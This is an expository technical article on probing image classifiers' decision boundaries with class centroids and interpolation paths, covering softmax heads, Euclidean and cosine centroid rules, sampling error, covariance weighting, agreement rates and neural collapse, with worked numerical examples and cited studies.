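# Class centroids and interpolation paths as probes of decision boundaries in learned image embeddings

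## Embeddings, classifier heads and decision boundaries

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as daisy, rose or tulip. In a neural network classifier, a long stack of layers called the encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, its embedding. A final layer, the head, turns the embedding into a score for each class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. The label changes somewhere between a picture labeled "rose" and one labeled "tulip". The places where it changes make up the decision boundary, whose position determines which differences between pictures affect the label.

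Two simple probes are meant to locate the decision boundary. One averages the embeddings of many pictures of each class to get a centroid per class, then compares a new embedding with those centroids. The other follows a path from one picture to another and records where the class changes. Both need only a trained network and some images, but they are easy to misread, largely because "the boundary" can mean any of three different surfaces.

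### From picture to class

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, set out the split in the usual notation. An image x is a long vector of pixel values. The encoder is a function h that maps it to a vector z = h(x), the embedding, which comes out of the last hidden layer. The head holds a weight vector w_k and a single number b_k, the bias, for every class k, and computes

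s_k = w_k·z + b_k

The dot product w_k·z multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. The score s_k is the logit of class k, and the network's label is the class with the largest logit. The head computes only weighted sums, so all the more complex processing happens inside h.

In Calvin University's teaching notebook *Image Embeddings*, students take EfficientNet-B0, a small network already trained on a large photograph collection, and retrain it to distinguish five kinds of flower. Each input picture is 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers. The encoder reduces these to an embedding of 1,280 numbers, and the head reduces the embedding to five logits. The head is a very small part of the network, with five weight vectors of 1,280 numbers each and five biases. After one pass through 2,936 training photographs, the network labels 86% of the held-out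 photographs correctly.

Logits can be any size and sign, so networks usually convert them to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Softmax keeps the order of the classes, so the largest logit also gets the largest probability. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, because the extra factor cancels in the division. A logit of 12 therefore means nothing taken alone. What carries the information is the gap between two logits, the margin:

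m_ij(z) = s_i − s_j = (w_i − w_j)·z + b_i − b_j

The margin equals the logarithm of p_i / p_j. At a margin of zero the two classes are equally probable, and at a margin of 2 class i is about 7.4 times as probable as class j. Either way a third class may be more probable than both.

### The flat boundary in embedding space

A classifier cuts up the space of its inputs into decision regions, one per class, and the decision boundaries are where the regions meet. For a linear classifier like the head, Bishop and Bishop (2024), in *Single-layer Networks*, a textbook chapter, derive the boundary between two classes by setting their scores equal. With the head's weights this gives

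(w_i − w_j)·z + b_i − b_j = 0

which is the statement that the margin is zero. The equation describes a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it: a line in a plane, a plane in ordinary space, a 1,279-dimensional "hyperplane" among the flower embeddings.

If z and z′ both lie on the surface, subtracting one equation from the other cancels the biases and leaves (w_i − w_j)·(z − z′) = 0, so w_i − w_j is perpendicular to the surface. The weights therefore set the boundary's orientation, and the biases shift it without rotating it. The distance from an embedding to the surface is its margin divided by the length of w_i − w_j, with the sign showing the side. Because this length differs from pair to pair, raw margins for different pairs of classes cannot be compared as distances.

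With more than two classes, the predicted class changes only on the part of each surface where the two equal logits are also the highest. For example, an embedding with equal logits for rose and tulip can still lie well inside the region classified as sunflower, if the sunflower logit is higher than both.

Bishop and Bishop also prove that every region of such a classifier is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region stays inside it. Each logit along the line is a weighted average of its values at the two ends, so if class k has the top logit at both ends, it has the top logit at every point between them. A straight line through embedding space therefore cannot re-enter a class's region after leaving it.

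### The curved boundary in image space

Nobody feeds a classifier embeddings, though. People feed it pictures, and the boundary among pictures is the set of images x for which

(w_i − w_j)·h(x) + b_i − b_j = 0

This equation differs from the previous one only in replacing z with h(x). Because h is a deep nonlinear function, the flat surface in embedding space corresponds to a curved one in input space.

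A toy encoder shows how a straight boundary in embedding space can be curved in pixel space. Suppose a picture consists of two pixel values (p, q), measured as differences from an average so that they can be negative, and the encoder outputs the embedding (p², q). Suppose also that the head uses the first coordinate as the logit for class A and the second as the logit for class B. The boundary in embedding space is the straight line where the coordinates are equal, but in pixel space it is the parabola q = p². The pictures (−2, 1) and (2, 1) both belong to class A, since 4 is more than 1, but their midpoint (0, 1) belongs to class B. Class A's region in pixel space is therefore not convex, and a straight path between two of its pictures can pass through class B.

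In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much boundaries bend in pixel space, using ResNets (a common family of image networks) trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They defined the boundary between two classes as the set of images whose two logits are equal, found points on it near 50 correctly classified test images, and computed the curvature there in every direction. At each point, the boundary bent towards the test image in some directions and away from it in others. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature near test images tended to be negative, which in their convention means that the boundary bows away from the image. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images altered to fool it, made the boundary markedly flatter. Training method affected curvature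 much more than architecture or test accuracy did.

In one of their comparisons, the boundary was less curved where it separated two real test images than where it separated a test image from a nearby copy altered to change the label. A path between two photographs may therefore cross a less curved part of the boundary than the part closest to either photograph. This evidence comes from small images and a few networks, and it doesn't establish how curved the boundary of a much larger classifier is.

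Every point on the image-space boundary is a displayable array of pixels, even if it looks like a double exposure. But a point on the flat boundary in embedding space may not correspond to any image, because the encoder's outputs need not fill the space.

### The boundary that the network never computes

The centroid probe brings in a surface of its own. Write μ_k for the centroid of class k, the mean embedding of a set of its images. The nearest-centroid rule gives an embedding to the class with the closest centroid. With ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the rule switches from i to j where the two distances are equal, and squaring both and cancelling the shared term z·z leaves

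2(μ_i − μ_j)·z − ‖μ_i‖² + ‖μ_j‖² = 0

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. This too is a flat surface. It passes through the midpoint between the centroids, at right angles to the line joining them.

The nearest-centroid rule has the form of a classifier head with weights 2μ_k and biases −‖μ_k‖². *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) derives this equivalence, and *Distance-Based Image Classification* (Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues, 2013) gives an earlier, more general version. Mensink and colleagues add that lifting the restrictions on the weights and biases turns the rule into standard multi-class logistic regression, the same kind of model as a softmax head. A trained head therefore has more freedom than the centroid rule, because training can put w_k wherever the loss is lowest. An ordinary classifier does not compute class averages, so an analyst computes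 the centroids separately after training.

There is good reason to expect the two surfaces to differ. The flower network's head has five weight vectors in a space of 1,280 dimensions, so at least 1,275 independent directions exist in which an embedding can move without changing any logit. These directions make up the null space of the head. Euclidean distance to a centroid counts movement along all of them. The shape of the classes matters as well. An older textbook chapter, *Linear Models for Classification*, pictures two elongated, slanting clouds of points that a well-chosen line separates easily, yet which overlap badly when projected onto the line between their means. The difference of the means is the right direction when the points scatter equally in all directions around their mean, and it can be a poor one when they do not. (Under prolonged training the head's choices can drift towards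 those of the nearest-centroid rule, part of a pattern that Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse. Whether that has happened in a given network needs checking.)

The word "prototype" adds to the confusion. In Calvin University's notebook, "prototypes" are the rows of the head's weight matrix, while Snell and colleagues use the word for class means. A weight row is a direction, correctly drawn in the notebook as an arrow from the origin, whereas a class mean is a location among the embeddings. Anyone who computes one and describes it as the other will therefore describe the wrong boundary.

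### Where the centroid rule came from

Classifying by the nearest class mean is an old idea in pattern recognition, and Mensink and colleagues cite earlier work on it. In 2013 they applied it to images on a large scale because photograph collections keep growing, and a conventional classifier needs a lot of computation to retrain whenever a new category appears. With class means, adding a category only requires computing one average. In a test with about 10,000 classes, computing the means took 3 minutes of processor time on their smaller image descriptions, while training a standard linear classifier on the same descriptions took 9 days.

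They used Fisher vectors, which are long, hand-designed numerical summaries of local texture and colour, rather than learned embeddings in today's sense. On a thousand-class benchmark, nearest-mean classification with plain Euclidean distance left the true class out of its five best guesses for 68.0% of test images. They then learned a linear transformation that pulled images towards their own class mean and away from the others. This reduced the error to 37.0%, slightly better than the 38.2% of the standard linear classifier. They also scored an artificial vector equal to the mean of the gondola class. Euclidean distance, even after they had tuned its overall scale, gave "gondola" a probability of 4.4%, while the learned distance gave it 99.7%. Only the distance measure had changed, not the class means, which is a good reason to distrust any centroid comparison whose distance measure nobody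 has examined.

Snell and colleagues trained the encoder itself for centroid classification. Their prototypical networks address few-shot classification, where a system must recognise new classes from a handful of examples. Each training round picks some classes at random, averages the embeddings of a few images from each class to get its centroid, and scores other images by a softmax over their negative squared distances to the centroids. The encoder's weights are then updated so that images land nearer to the right centroid. On photographs from classes absent from training, with five candidate classes and five examples of each, the method reached 68.2% accuracy, against 49.8% for nearest-neighbour matching on embeddings from a conventionally trained classifier. Both figures come from small networks of 2017. A prototypical network's output is determined by the centroid rule, so the rule's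 boundary is the network's own decision boundary. Applying the same rule to an ordinary classifier lacks this justification, because the classifier was not trained to use it.

### What each probe asks

Comparing an embedding with class centroids shows which class it resembles on average, based on how the embeddings of known images lie around it. This can be informative even when it disagrees with the network's label. For example, an image that the network labels "rose" is worth checking if its embedding is closer to the tulip centroid. But the classifier head assigns the label without using the centroids.

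Following a path between two images shows where the output changes along that path. If every step is an image passed through the whole network, this locates a crossing of the decision boundary in image space without using class centroids. The result is local, because other paths between the same two images (through pixels, embeddings, or the output of an image generator) can cross the boundary elsewhere.

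### A three-coordinate example

Later calculations use a small example with two classes, A and B, and embeddings with three coordinates, z = (z₁, z₂, z₃). The head has weights w_A = (1, 0, 0) and w_B = (0, 1, 0) and no biases. The logit of A is therefore z₁, the logit of B is z₂, and the margin of A over B is z₁ − z₂. The head's decision boundary is the plane z₁ = z₂. The third coordinate affects neither logit, so the direction (0, 0, 1) spans the head's null space.

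Let the centroids be μ_A = (4, 1, 1) and μ_B = (1, 3, 3). The head assigns each centroid to its own class. At μ_A the margin is 3, and softmax gives A a probability of about 95%. At μ_B the margin is −2, and B gets about 88%.

The centroids differ in the third coordinate as well as in the other two, and that is enough to pull the boundaries apart. Putting them into the equation for the nearest-centroid boundary gives

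6z₁ − 4z₂ − 4z₃ + 1 = 0

with A on the positive side. Here z₃ counts exactly as much as z₂. The plane meets the head's plane at an angle of about 31 degrees, and embeddings in the wedges between them get different classes from the two rules.

For z = (3, 2, 1), the logits are 3 for A and 2 for B, so the head predicts A. The squared distance is 2 to μ_A and 9 to μ_B, so the centroid rule also predicts A. Raising the third coordinate from 1 to 4 doesn't change the logits, so the head's prediction and probabilities stay the same. But the squared distances become 11 and 6, so the centroid rule now predicts B.

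## Computing class centroids and measuring similarity to them

In the three-coordinate example, the centroid rule's prediction changed because of a coordinate that the head does not use. How often this happens depends on where the centroids lie and how the analyst measures closeness to them. A few choices determine both, and most are easy to make without noticing.

### Building the centroids

The computation itself takes a few lines of code. Run a set of labeled images through the trained network, with the same resizing and colour scaling as in training, and record each embedding. Then sort the embeddings by class and average each group, coordinate by coordinate:

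μ_k = (1/n_k) Σ z, summed over the n_k images of class k

Analysts usually compute centroids from the last hidden layer. This layer is well suited to probing a decision boundary because the network's own boundary is flat only there, so analysts can compare it directly with the flat boundary of the centroid rule. Centroids from an earlier layer show how far the classes have separated by that stage, but the network's boundary there is generally curved because more nonlinear processing follows.

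The next choice is between training images and held-out ones. Training pulls the embeddings of its own images into tighter groups than new images usually form, so training-set centroids describe the arrangement that training produced, while held-out centroids describe where fresh pictures land. Held-out images are the safer choice where there are enough of them. In either case, no image should count towards a centroid that later judges it. If μ′ is the average of the other n − 1 images in the class, then including z gives

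z − μ = ((n − 1)/n)(z − μ′)

Including z when computing its class centroid shortens the distance from z to that centroid by a fifth in a class of five images, but the effect is negligible in a class of a thousand.

Images can be grouped by their true label or by the label the network predicts. Averaging the embeddings that share a true label gives the centre of a category, including the images the network misclassifies. Averaging those that share a predicted label gives the centre of the images inside one decision region. Because the head's decision regions are convex, this average always lies in the same region, so the head always assigns it to its own class. Testing whether the head assigns each centroid to its own class is therefore informative only with true labels, and even then it is a weak check.

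Dividing an embedding by its length gives a unit vector, which keeps the direction but discards the length. Doing this before averaging rather than after can change the direction of the class centroid. For example, if a class has two embeddings, (10, 0) and (0, 1), their plain average is (5, 0.5), which points less than 6 degrees away from the first embedding. Normalising the embeddings first gives an average that points 45 degrees from each. Averaging first lets long embeddings dominate, which may be what the analyst wants if length carries information, but the analyst should choose the order deliberately.

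### The Euclidean and cosine boundaries

The Euclidean rule has the form of a linear head. Halving the weights and biases given earlier leaves its boundaries where they were, and class k then has the score

μ_k·z − ‖μ_k‖²/2

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, μ_k·z / (‖μ_k‖‖z‖). The length of z is common to all classes, so it cannot affect which class wins. What remains is a linear head with weights μ_k/‖μ_k‖ and no biases, whose boundary between classes i and j is

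(μ_i/‖μ_i‖ − μ_j/‖μ_j‖)·z = 0

The cosine boundary has no bias term, so it passes through the origin. The cosine rule therefore gives z and 3z the same class, while the Euclidean rule may not. If the two centroids have equal length, the Euclidean biases cancel, the common length drops out of the cosine formula, and both boundaries reduce to (μ_i − μ_j)·z = 0.

In the running example, μ_A = (4, 1, 1) has squared length 18 and μ_B = (1, 3, 3) has squared length 19. These are nearly equal, so the planes should nearly coincide. The Euclidean one was

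6z₁ − 4z₂ − 4z₃ + 1 = 0

and the cosine one, scaled to the same first coefficient, is

6z₁ − 3.81z₂ − 3.81z₃ = 0

The angle between the two rules' boundary planes is about 1.4 degrees. Both rules put (3, 2, 1) in A and (3, 2, 4) in B, but far from the origin even this small angle can separate the planes enough for the rules to disagree. The squared distances from (9, 7, 7) are 97 to μ_A and 96 to μ_B, so the Euclidean rule chooses B. The cosines are 0.881 with μ_A and 0.875 with μ_B, so the cosine rule chooses A.

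Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank all neighbours identically when the vectors have length 1. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) gives a short proof that the squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, twice the "cosine distance" 1 − cos θ. The centroids need normalising too, because the mean of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they are all the same, and a scattered class has a shorter mean than a compact one.

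### Subtracting the mean

Shifting every embedding by the same amount leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but changes the angles measured from the origin, which is often a poor reference point. Many encoders end with a step that sets negative values to zero, so their embeddings have only non-negative coordinates. The cosine between two such embeddings cannot be negative, and much of each vector may be a component that all images share.

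The class centroids (10, 2) and (10, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which makes them look nearly identical. Subtracting their mean, (10, 1), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1. The first coordinate is the same for both centroids, so it doesn't help distinguish the classes, but it is large enough to dominate the cosine before the mean is subtracted.

With two classes, the centred cosine between centroids is always −1, so it is not evidence of strong separation. Subtracting the midpoint leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions, however close the centroids are. Centring does usefully change the decision boundary. In the running example, the midpoint is (2.5, 2, 2) and the centred centroids are (1.5, −1, −1) and (−1.5, 1, 1). These have equal lengths, so the cosine rule now gives exactly the same boundary plane as the Euclidean rule. With three or more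 classes, the centred centroids generally differ in length, and the two rules again give different boundaries.

Analysts also have to choose which mean to subtract. Suppose class A has 90 images and class B has 10. The average over all images lies a tenth of the way from μ_A to μ_B. Measuring cosines from that point makes the boundary pass through it, well inside the region that the Euclidean rule assigns to A. Subtracting the unweighted mean of the centroids avoids this. Whichever mean an analyst uses, they must also subtract it from new embeddings before comparing them.

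### Sampling error in a centroid

A centroid computed from 20 images is an estimate of the one that unlimited images would give. Let e_k be the length of the error for class k. By the triangle inequality, swapping the estimated centroid for the true one changes any embedding's distance to it by at most e_k. So if z is closer to μ_i than to μ_j, the assignment is safe whenever

‖z − μ_j‖ − ‖z − μ_i‖ > e_i + e_j

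With more than two classes, the condition has to hold against every other class. Bagchi, Majhi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings*, develop nearest-centroid certificates that allow for centroid error in a harder setting, where each data point is a summary of a shape's topology. For ordinary embeddings, the triangle inequality is enough to derive such a certificate.

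If r_k is the root-mean-square distance of the images in class k from their true centroid, the typical size of e_k is r_k/√n_k, the root-mean-square error of the estimated centroid. Suppose r_k = 3 for both classes in the running example, with 25 images each. Each error is then about 0.6, and their sum is 1.2. The embedding (3, 2, 1) lies 1.41 from μ_A and 3.00 from μ_B. The gap of 1.59 is larger than 1.2, so the assignment passes. For (3, 2, 4), the distances are 3.32 and 2.45. The gap is only 0.87, so the assignment fails, and it would need about 50 images per class to pass.

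These are typical errors, so the actual error can be larger. For a better estimate, an analyst can bootstrap the centroid by redrawing n_k images from the class with replacement, recomputing the centroid, repeating this several hundred times, and taking a high percentile of the distance it moves. The test is also conservative, because in a high-dimensional space most of the error is usually perpendicular to the line between the centroids and hardly affects which one is nearer. An analyst who has run the bootstrap can instead count how often the assignment of z changes.

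Classes with few images look farther away than they are, because error in the centroid adds r_k²/n_k, on average, to its squared distance from a new embedding. With r_k = 3, the added amount is 1.8 for a class of five images and 0.009 for a class of a thousand. Using equal numbers of images per class removes most of this bias.

The number of images averaged into each centroid can greatly affect classification accuracy. In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, Herzog and Wang kept several encoders fixed, averaged the embeddings of a few images per class, and assigned each test image to the class mean with the highest cosine similarity. One encoder was CLIP, which learned from captioned photographs to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Averaged over 11 image collections, CLIP's accuracy was 43.4% with one image per class, 63.8% with four and 73.5% with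 sixteen. These gains came only from changing the centroids. Going from eight images to sixteen still added almost 4 percentage points, so more images would probably raise accuracy further.

### Classes with several clusters

More images do not help if the class has no single centre. Suppose class A consists of two equal groups of embeddings, around (−4, 0) and (4, 0), and class B of one group around (3, 3). The centroid of A is (0, 0), where there are no images. A typical member of A at (4, 0) lies 4 units from its own centroid and 3.16 from B's, so the nearest-centroid rule assigns it to B. A linear head could classify all three groups correctly with a boundary at z₂ = 1.5.

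One remedy is to give each class several centroids. In *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2022) built networks without the usual linear head. They clustered the embeddings within each class into groups of roughly equal size and assigned each image to the class of the nearest cluster centre, or "sub-centroid". During training, they alternated between updating the clusters and adjusting the encoder to move images closer to a sub-centroid of the right class. They clustered a store of embeddings from recent batches because clustering the full training set at every step would have been too slow.

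On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, these networks beat the same architectures with ordinary heads by 0.24 to 0.32 percentage points. Accuracy rose with the number of sub-centroids per class, from 77.31% with one to 77.54% with two, 77.68% with three and 77.80% with four. The ordinary head reached 77.52%. In a smaller network, replacing the cluster centres with the embeddings of actual training photographs lowered accuracy only from 76.49% to 76.37%. Each decision then came with photographs that a person could inspect.

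In *Learning Intra-class Multimodal Distributions with Orthonormal Matrices*, Goto, Nakata and colleagues object that this design counts an image lying between two sub-centroids only towards the nearer one, and that the stored embeddings use so much memory that Wang and colleagues had to stop at four sub-centroids per class. Their alternative gives each class a small set of perpendicular directions and scores an image on all of them together. They report a further gain of 0.7 points on ImageNet with one standard network.

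These results are at most suggestive for probing an existing classifier, because both groups trained their encoders to suit the rule. Goto and colleagues also argue that ordinary training, with one weight vector per class, draws each class into a single cluster. If so, sub-centroids should matter less for a classifier tested on the classes it learned than for a general-purpose encoder such as CLIP, whose training never used those classes.

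An analyst can still cluster each class's embeddings after training and see whether the assignments change, but this has two drawbacks. Splitting a class's images among K equal clusters multiplies the error of each centre by up to √K. Also, the region of a class with several sub-centroids is a union of convex cells and may not be convex, whereas the head's regions always are. Adding sub-centroids describes the embeddings more closely, but beyond some point it produces shapes that the head's boundary cannot have.

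### Whether a cosine measures similarity

These measurements assume that distances and angles between embeddings are meaningful. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that this assumption can fail for some models. They studied recommender systems that predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of a user embedding and an item embedding. Doubling one coordinate in every user embedding and halving it in every item embedding leaves each prediction the same but changes the cosines between items. One common training objective does not favour any of these rescalings over the others. In an extreme case, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

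Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Three reasonable rescalings of one trained model gave visibly different maps of item similarity. Under a second objective, which penalises the size of the two sets of embeddings separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, and rotation does not change cosines. However, a unique solution need not give meaningful similarities, and they leave open whether this one gives the best.

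The same arithmetic applies to an image classifier. In the running example, multiplying the first coordinate of every embedding by 10 and changing the head's weight for A from (1, 0, 0) to (0.1, 0, 0) leaves every logit unchanged but raises the cosine between the two centroids from 0.54 to 0.93. Two networks can therefore produce the same logits for every image but different similarities between the same two classes. This example doesn't show whether real training leaves the scales free to vary this much. The proof by Steck and colleagues covers only linear models, but they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. Their suggested remedies include training with cosine similarity from the start and standardising the data before training.

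Bouhsine replies to them in a single-author preprint. He accepts the mathematics but blames a mismatch between training and measurement. He argues that a model trained on dot products has no reason to produce meaningful angles, and that normalising its embeddings afterwards cannot repair them. He points out that the same rescaling also affects Euclidean distance. He proposes keeping the embeddings at unit length during training, which he says eliminates the ambiguity. His proof has a gap because it assumes that a sum is zero only if every term is zero, though positive and negative terms could cancel. The conclusion does hold for a large and varied enough set of embeddings. Both papers have the same practical implication for most ordinary classifiers, because a softmax head trains on dot products.

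CLIP trains on unit vectors, so by Bouhsine's standard its similarities should be reliable. But several papers that Herzog and Wang review claim that its image-to-image similarities are not. CLIP's training compares images only with text, so these papers argue that it doesn't fix the distance between two images. Two photographs can be equally similar to the text "cat" whether they lie close together or far apart.

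Herzog and Wang reply that one text leaves that freedom but many texts remove it. In a space of d dimensions, an image's similarities to d texts give d linear equations for its d coordinates. If the text embeddings are linearly independent, there is one solution, so the image–text similarities determine the image–image ones. The argument treats the text embeddings as fixed points, which Herzog and Wang acknowledge do not exist in reality. It also shows only that the distances are determined, not that they are the right ones for a given purpose.

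Herzog and Wang's experiments are harder to dismiss. An earlier paper had blamed misalignment for CLIP's poor results when it used one cat or dog photograph to find others of the same kind. Herzog and Wang repeated the test with DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from images alone and so cannot have this problem. On a scale where 100 means that every matching image ranks above all the others, CLIP scored 87.1, DINOv2 81.8 and DINOv3 84.3. Using the average of sixteen photographs per class, CLIP classified 99.7% of the cats and dogs correctly. Herzog and Wang argue that the evidence offered for misalignment has another explanation, which is that two photographs of cats differ in background, pose and style, and a general-purpose embedding records all of that. They do not claim to have strictly disproved misalignment.

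Keeping only the directions in which the names of object classes vary improved image search in every CLIP-type model tested. The same projection made search slightly worse when the task was to match weather or time of day. Cosine similarity over all coordinates does not favor the directions related to the class label, so neither does using it to compare an image with a class centroid.

### Weighting by covariance

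One response is to stop treating all directions alike. If Σ is the covariance matrix of embeddings around their class means, pooled over the classes, the Mahalanobis distance

√((z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k))

counts a step as large when it runs in a direction where images of one class rarely differ. The nearest-centroid rule with this distance is again linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ_k, and statisticians know it as linear discriminant analysis. It also disposes of the rescaling problem. Stretching a coordinate stretches Σ to match, and the two effects cancel, so the two equivalent networks above would give identical distances.

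In Herzog and Wang's tests, this rule raised CLIP's accuracy with sixteen images per class from 73.5% to 79.5%. With one image per class, accuracy fell to 2.3%, because a single image cannot show how images vary within its class. The covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate because it has so many distinct entries, about 820,000 for the 1,280-dimensional flower embeddings.

A related proposal concerns directions, such as the line between two centroids or a row of head weights. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, compare two directions u and v by

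uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

where Σ is now the covariance of all the test data. For directions Σ appears directly, and for points it appears inverted, which is easy to get wrong. The reasoning, set out in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), is that directions in which the data barely vary cannot affect classification. In the 8,192-dimensional space studied there, the data effectively occupied fewer than 100 dimensions, and the thousands of others added noise to an ordinary cosine.

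Ying and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of language models and measured how well each separated the classes of a different dataset. In their main test, the weighted cosine between a classifier and one trained on the new data accounted for 98% of the variance in that performance, against 44% for the plain cosine. The 98% fell to 79% when the reference direction was a difference of class means, which is the kind of direction that centroids give. All three models were text models (two versions of Llama and one of Qwen) and every task had two classes, so the 98% may not hold for image embeddings and would need to be tested there.

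### Centroids on a map of farmland

*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for reporting a centroid comparison because it gives more detail than most readers will need. The task was to distinguish cultivated from non-cultivated land in Maine, using labels from a US government crop map. The data were AlphaEarth embeddings, 64-dimensional unit vectors that each summarise a year of satellite observations of a 10-metre square of ground. The researchers averaged the embeddings of each class, normalised the result, and checked that medians gave similar results.

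The two centroids were 42.2 degrees apart. On average, a pixel had a cosine similarity of 0.808 with its own class's centroid and 0.599 with the other. Assigning each pixel to the nearer centroid was correct 90.2% of the time, while trained classifiers on the same embeddings reached about 93.5% to 93.8%. Always answering "non-cultivated" would score 78% to 82%, so 90.2% is much less impressive than it sounds.

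The similarity to the other centroid adds no evidence because it follows from the other two figures. The cosine of 42.2 degrees is 0.741, and 0.741 × 0.808 is 0.599. A cosine of 0.808 is an angle of about 36 degrees, which is larger than the 21 degrees between each centroid and the boundary. The rule still works for most pixels because most of the scatter is parallel to the boundary.

Mughees and colleagues attribute the trained classifiers' advantage to a more flexible boundary, but this cannot fully explain it, because one of those classifiers was logistic regression, whose boundary is as flat as the centroid rule's. Logistic regression scored 93.5% when trained on all the pixels, where non-cultivated land dominates, and 92.1% when trained on equal numbers from each class. The centroid rule also ignores how common each class is, which may account for nearly half of its deficit against logistic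 regression. The rest would then come from where the plane lies.

The paper does not report the centroid rule's accuracy on cultivated land separately, even though cultivated pixels are the minority and the harder class. The best trained classifier found 86% of them, compared with 95% of the others. It is also unclear which pixels produced the 90.2%, because one table lists it among statistics for all 192 sampled patches of land and another lists it among results for the 20 held-out patches.

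Mughees and colleagues are more careful about sampling error. They treat the patch as the independent unit, since neighbouring pixels resemble one another. The training pool has 172 patches, so a bootstrap for these centroids should redraw whole patches. Using the pool's 8.6 million pixels as n in r/√n would make the estimated error misleadingly small. They also note that "cultivated" covers potatoes, hay and blueberries, that plots of the embeddings show sub-clusters, and that a mixture of several centres may describe the class better than one.

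## Checking whether the centroid rule agrees with the classifier

On the farmland map, the centroid rule classified about 90.2% of pixels correctly and logistic regression about 93.5%. If both figures describe the same pixels, the two rules could have disagreed on anywhere from 3.3% to 16.3% of them. The disagreement would be lowest if the centroid rule also misclassified every pixel that logistic regression did, and highest if they never misclassified the same pixel. Accuracy doesn't measure how often the rules agree, because it compares each one with the true labels. Centroids describe a classifier only where both choose the same class, so an analyst has to compare their predictions directly.

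### The agreement rate

The check starts by passing a set of held-out images through the network. For each image, the analyst records the class with the highest logit and the class with the nearest centroid. The agreement rate is the share of images for which

argmax_k (w_k·z + b_k) = argmin_k ‖z − μ_k‖

where argmax and argmin pick out the class with the largest and the smallest value. For a cosine comparison, the right-hand side becomes the class with the highest cosine similarity.

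Once the centroids are computed, the test needs no true labels, so the analyst can run it on unlabeled images of the kind they want to explain. The agreement rate needs a baseline for comparison. If the head gives 80% of the images the same label, a rule that always predicts that label will agree with the head 80% of the time, even though it uses no information about the boundary.

The overall agreement rate can be high even when the rule fails for particular classes. To study the boundary between rose and tulip, an analyst should compute the rate on only the images whose two highest logits are rose and tulip. There are rarely enough images to do this for every pair. A thousand classes make 499,500 pairs, so 50,000 held-out images average about one image for every ten pairs. Even 50 images for a pair give only a rough estimate, because agreement on 45 of them is compatible with a true rate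 from about 79% to 96%.

The most serious problem with a high agreement rate is that it can hide disagreement on images near the boundary. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 images lie far from any boundary and the rules agree on all of them, but they agree on only half of the other 500. The overall rate is 97.5%, even though the centroid rule does no better than a coin toss between two classes near the boundary, where the probe is supposed to be informative. To detect this, we can sort the images by their distance from the head's boundary (the margin between the top two classes, i and j, divided by the length of w_i − w_j) and report the agreement rate separately for each tenth of the images.

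Some disagreement near the boundary is unavoidable, because the boundary moves during training. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the class probabilities from about 30 checkpoints, or saved stages of a network's training. On two small image networks, the probabilities varied much more between checkpoints for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. The paper combines this variation with the gap between the two highest probabilities to predict which images a network will misclassify. The same checkpoints can also provide a baseline for the centroid rule. If a network agrees with a slightly earlier version of itself on only 80% of its small-margin images, 78% agreement from the centroid rule is a good result.

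### Agreement without a shared boundary

The head and the centroid rule can agree on every real image and still have different boundaries. In the three-coordinate example, suppose all class A images have embeddings very close to μ_A = (4, 1, 1) and all class B images have embeddings very close to μ_B = (1, 3, 3). The head and the centroid rule then agree on every image, although their planes meet at 31 degrees. No images lie in the gap between the clusters, so many different planes would give the same labels.

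An analyst can compare the two planes directly, using only the images already averaged into the centroids. The angle between the planes is the angle between w_i − w_j and μ_i − μ_j. Like the plain cosines described earlier, this angle counts directions in which the embeddings hardly vary, and weighting it by the covariance of the embeddings corrects for that. The analyst can also compare where the planes cross the line from one centroid to the other. The centroid rule's plane always crosses it at the midpoint. In the example, the head's margin is 3 at μ_A and −2 at μ_B, so its plane crosses three-fifths of the way from A to B.

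The agreement rate and the angle serve different purposes. A high agreement rate may be enough for describing how the network sorts ordinary photographs. Using centroids to predict where the label changes between two photographs also requires the planes to match, because the prediction depends on how the classifier behaves in the gap.

### Neural collapse

In one well-studied case, the two boundaries do approach each other. Networks often reach nearly perfect accuracy on their training images long before training ends. Papyan and colleagues call everything after that point the terminal phase of training, and they found four changes in the last hidden layer during it:

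1. The embeddings of each class draw in towards their class mean, until the scatter within classes is negligible beside the distances between them.
2. The class means, after subtraction of the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another. The angles become as wide as the number of classes allows, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) for C classes. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and five flower classes would lie about 104 degrees apart.
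3. The head's weight vectors line up with these centred class means, up to one overall scale factor.
4. The head's choice approaches that of the nearest-centroid rule with Euclidean distance.

Together these four properties make up neural collapse. A network approaches them as training continues, and may show them only partially at the end of an ordinary training run.

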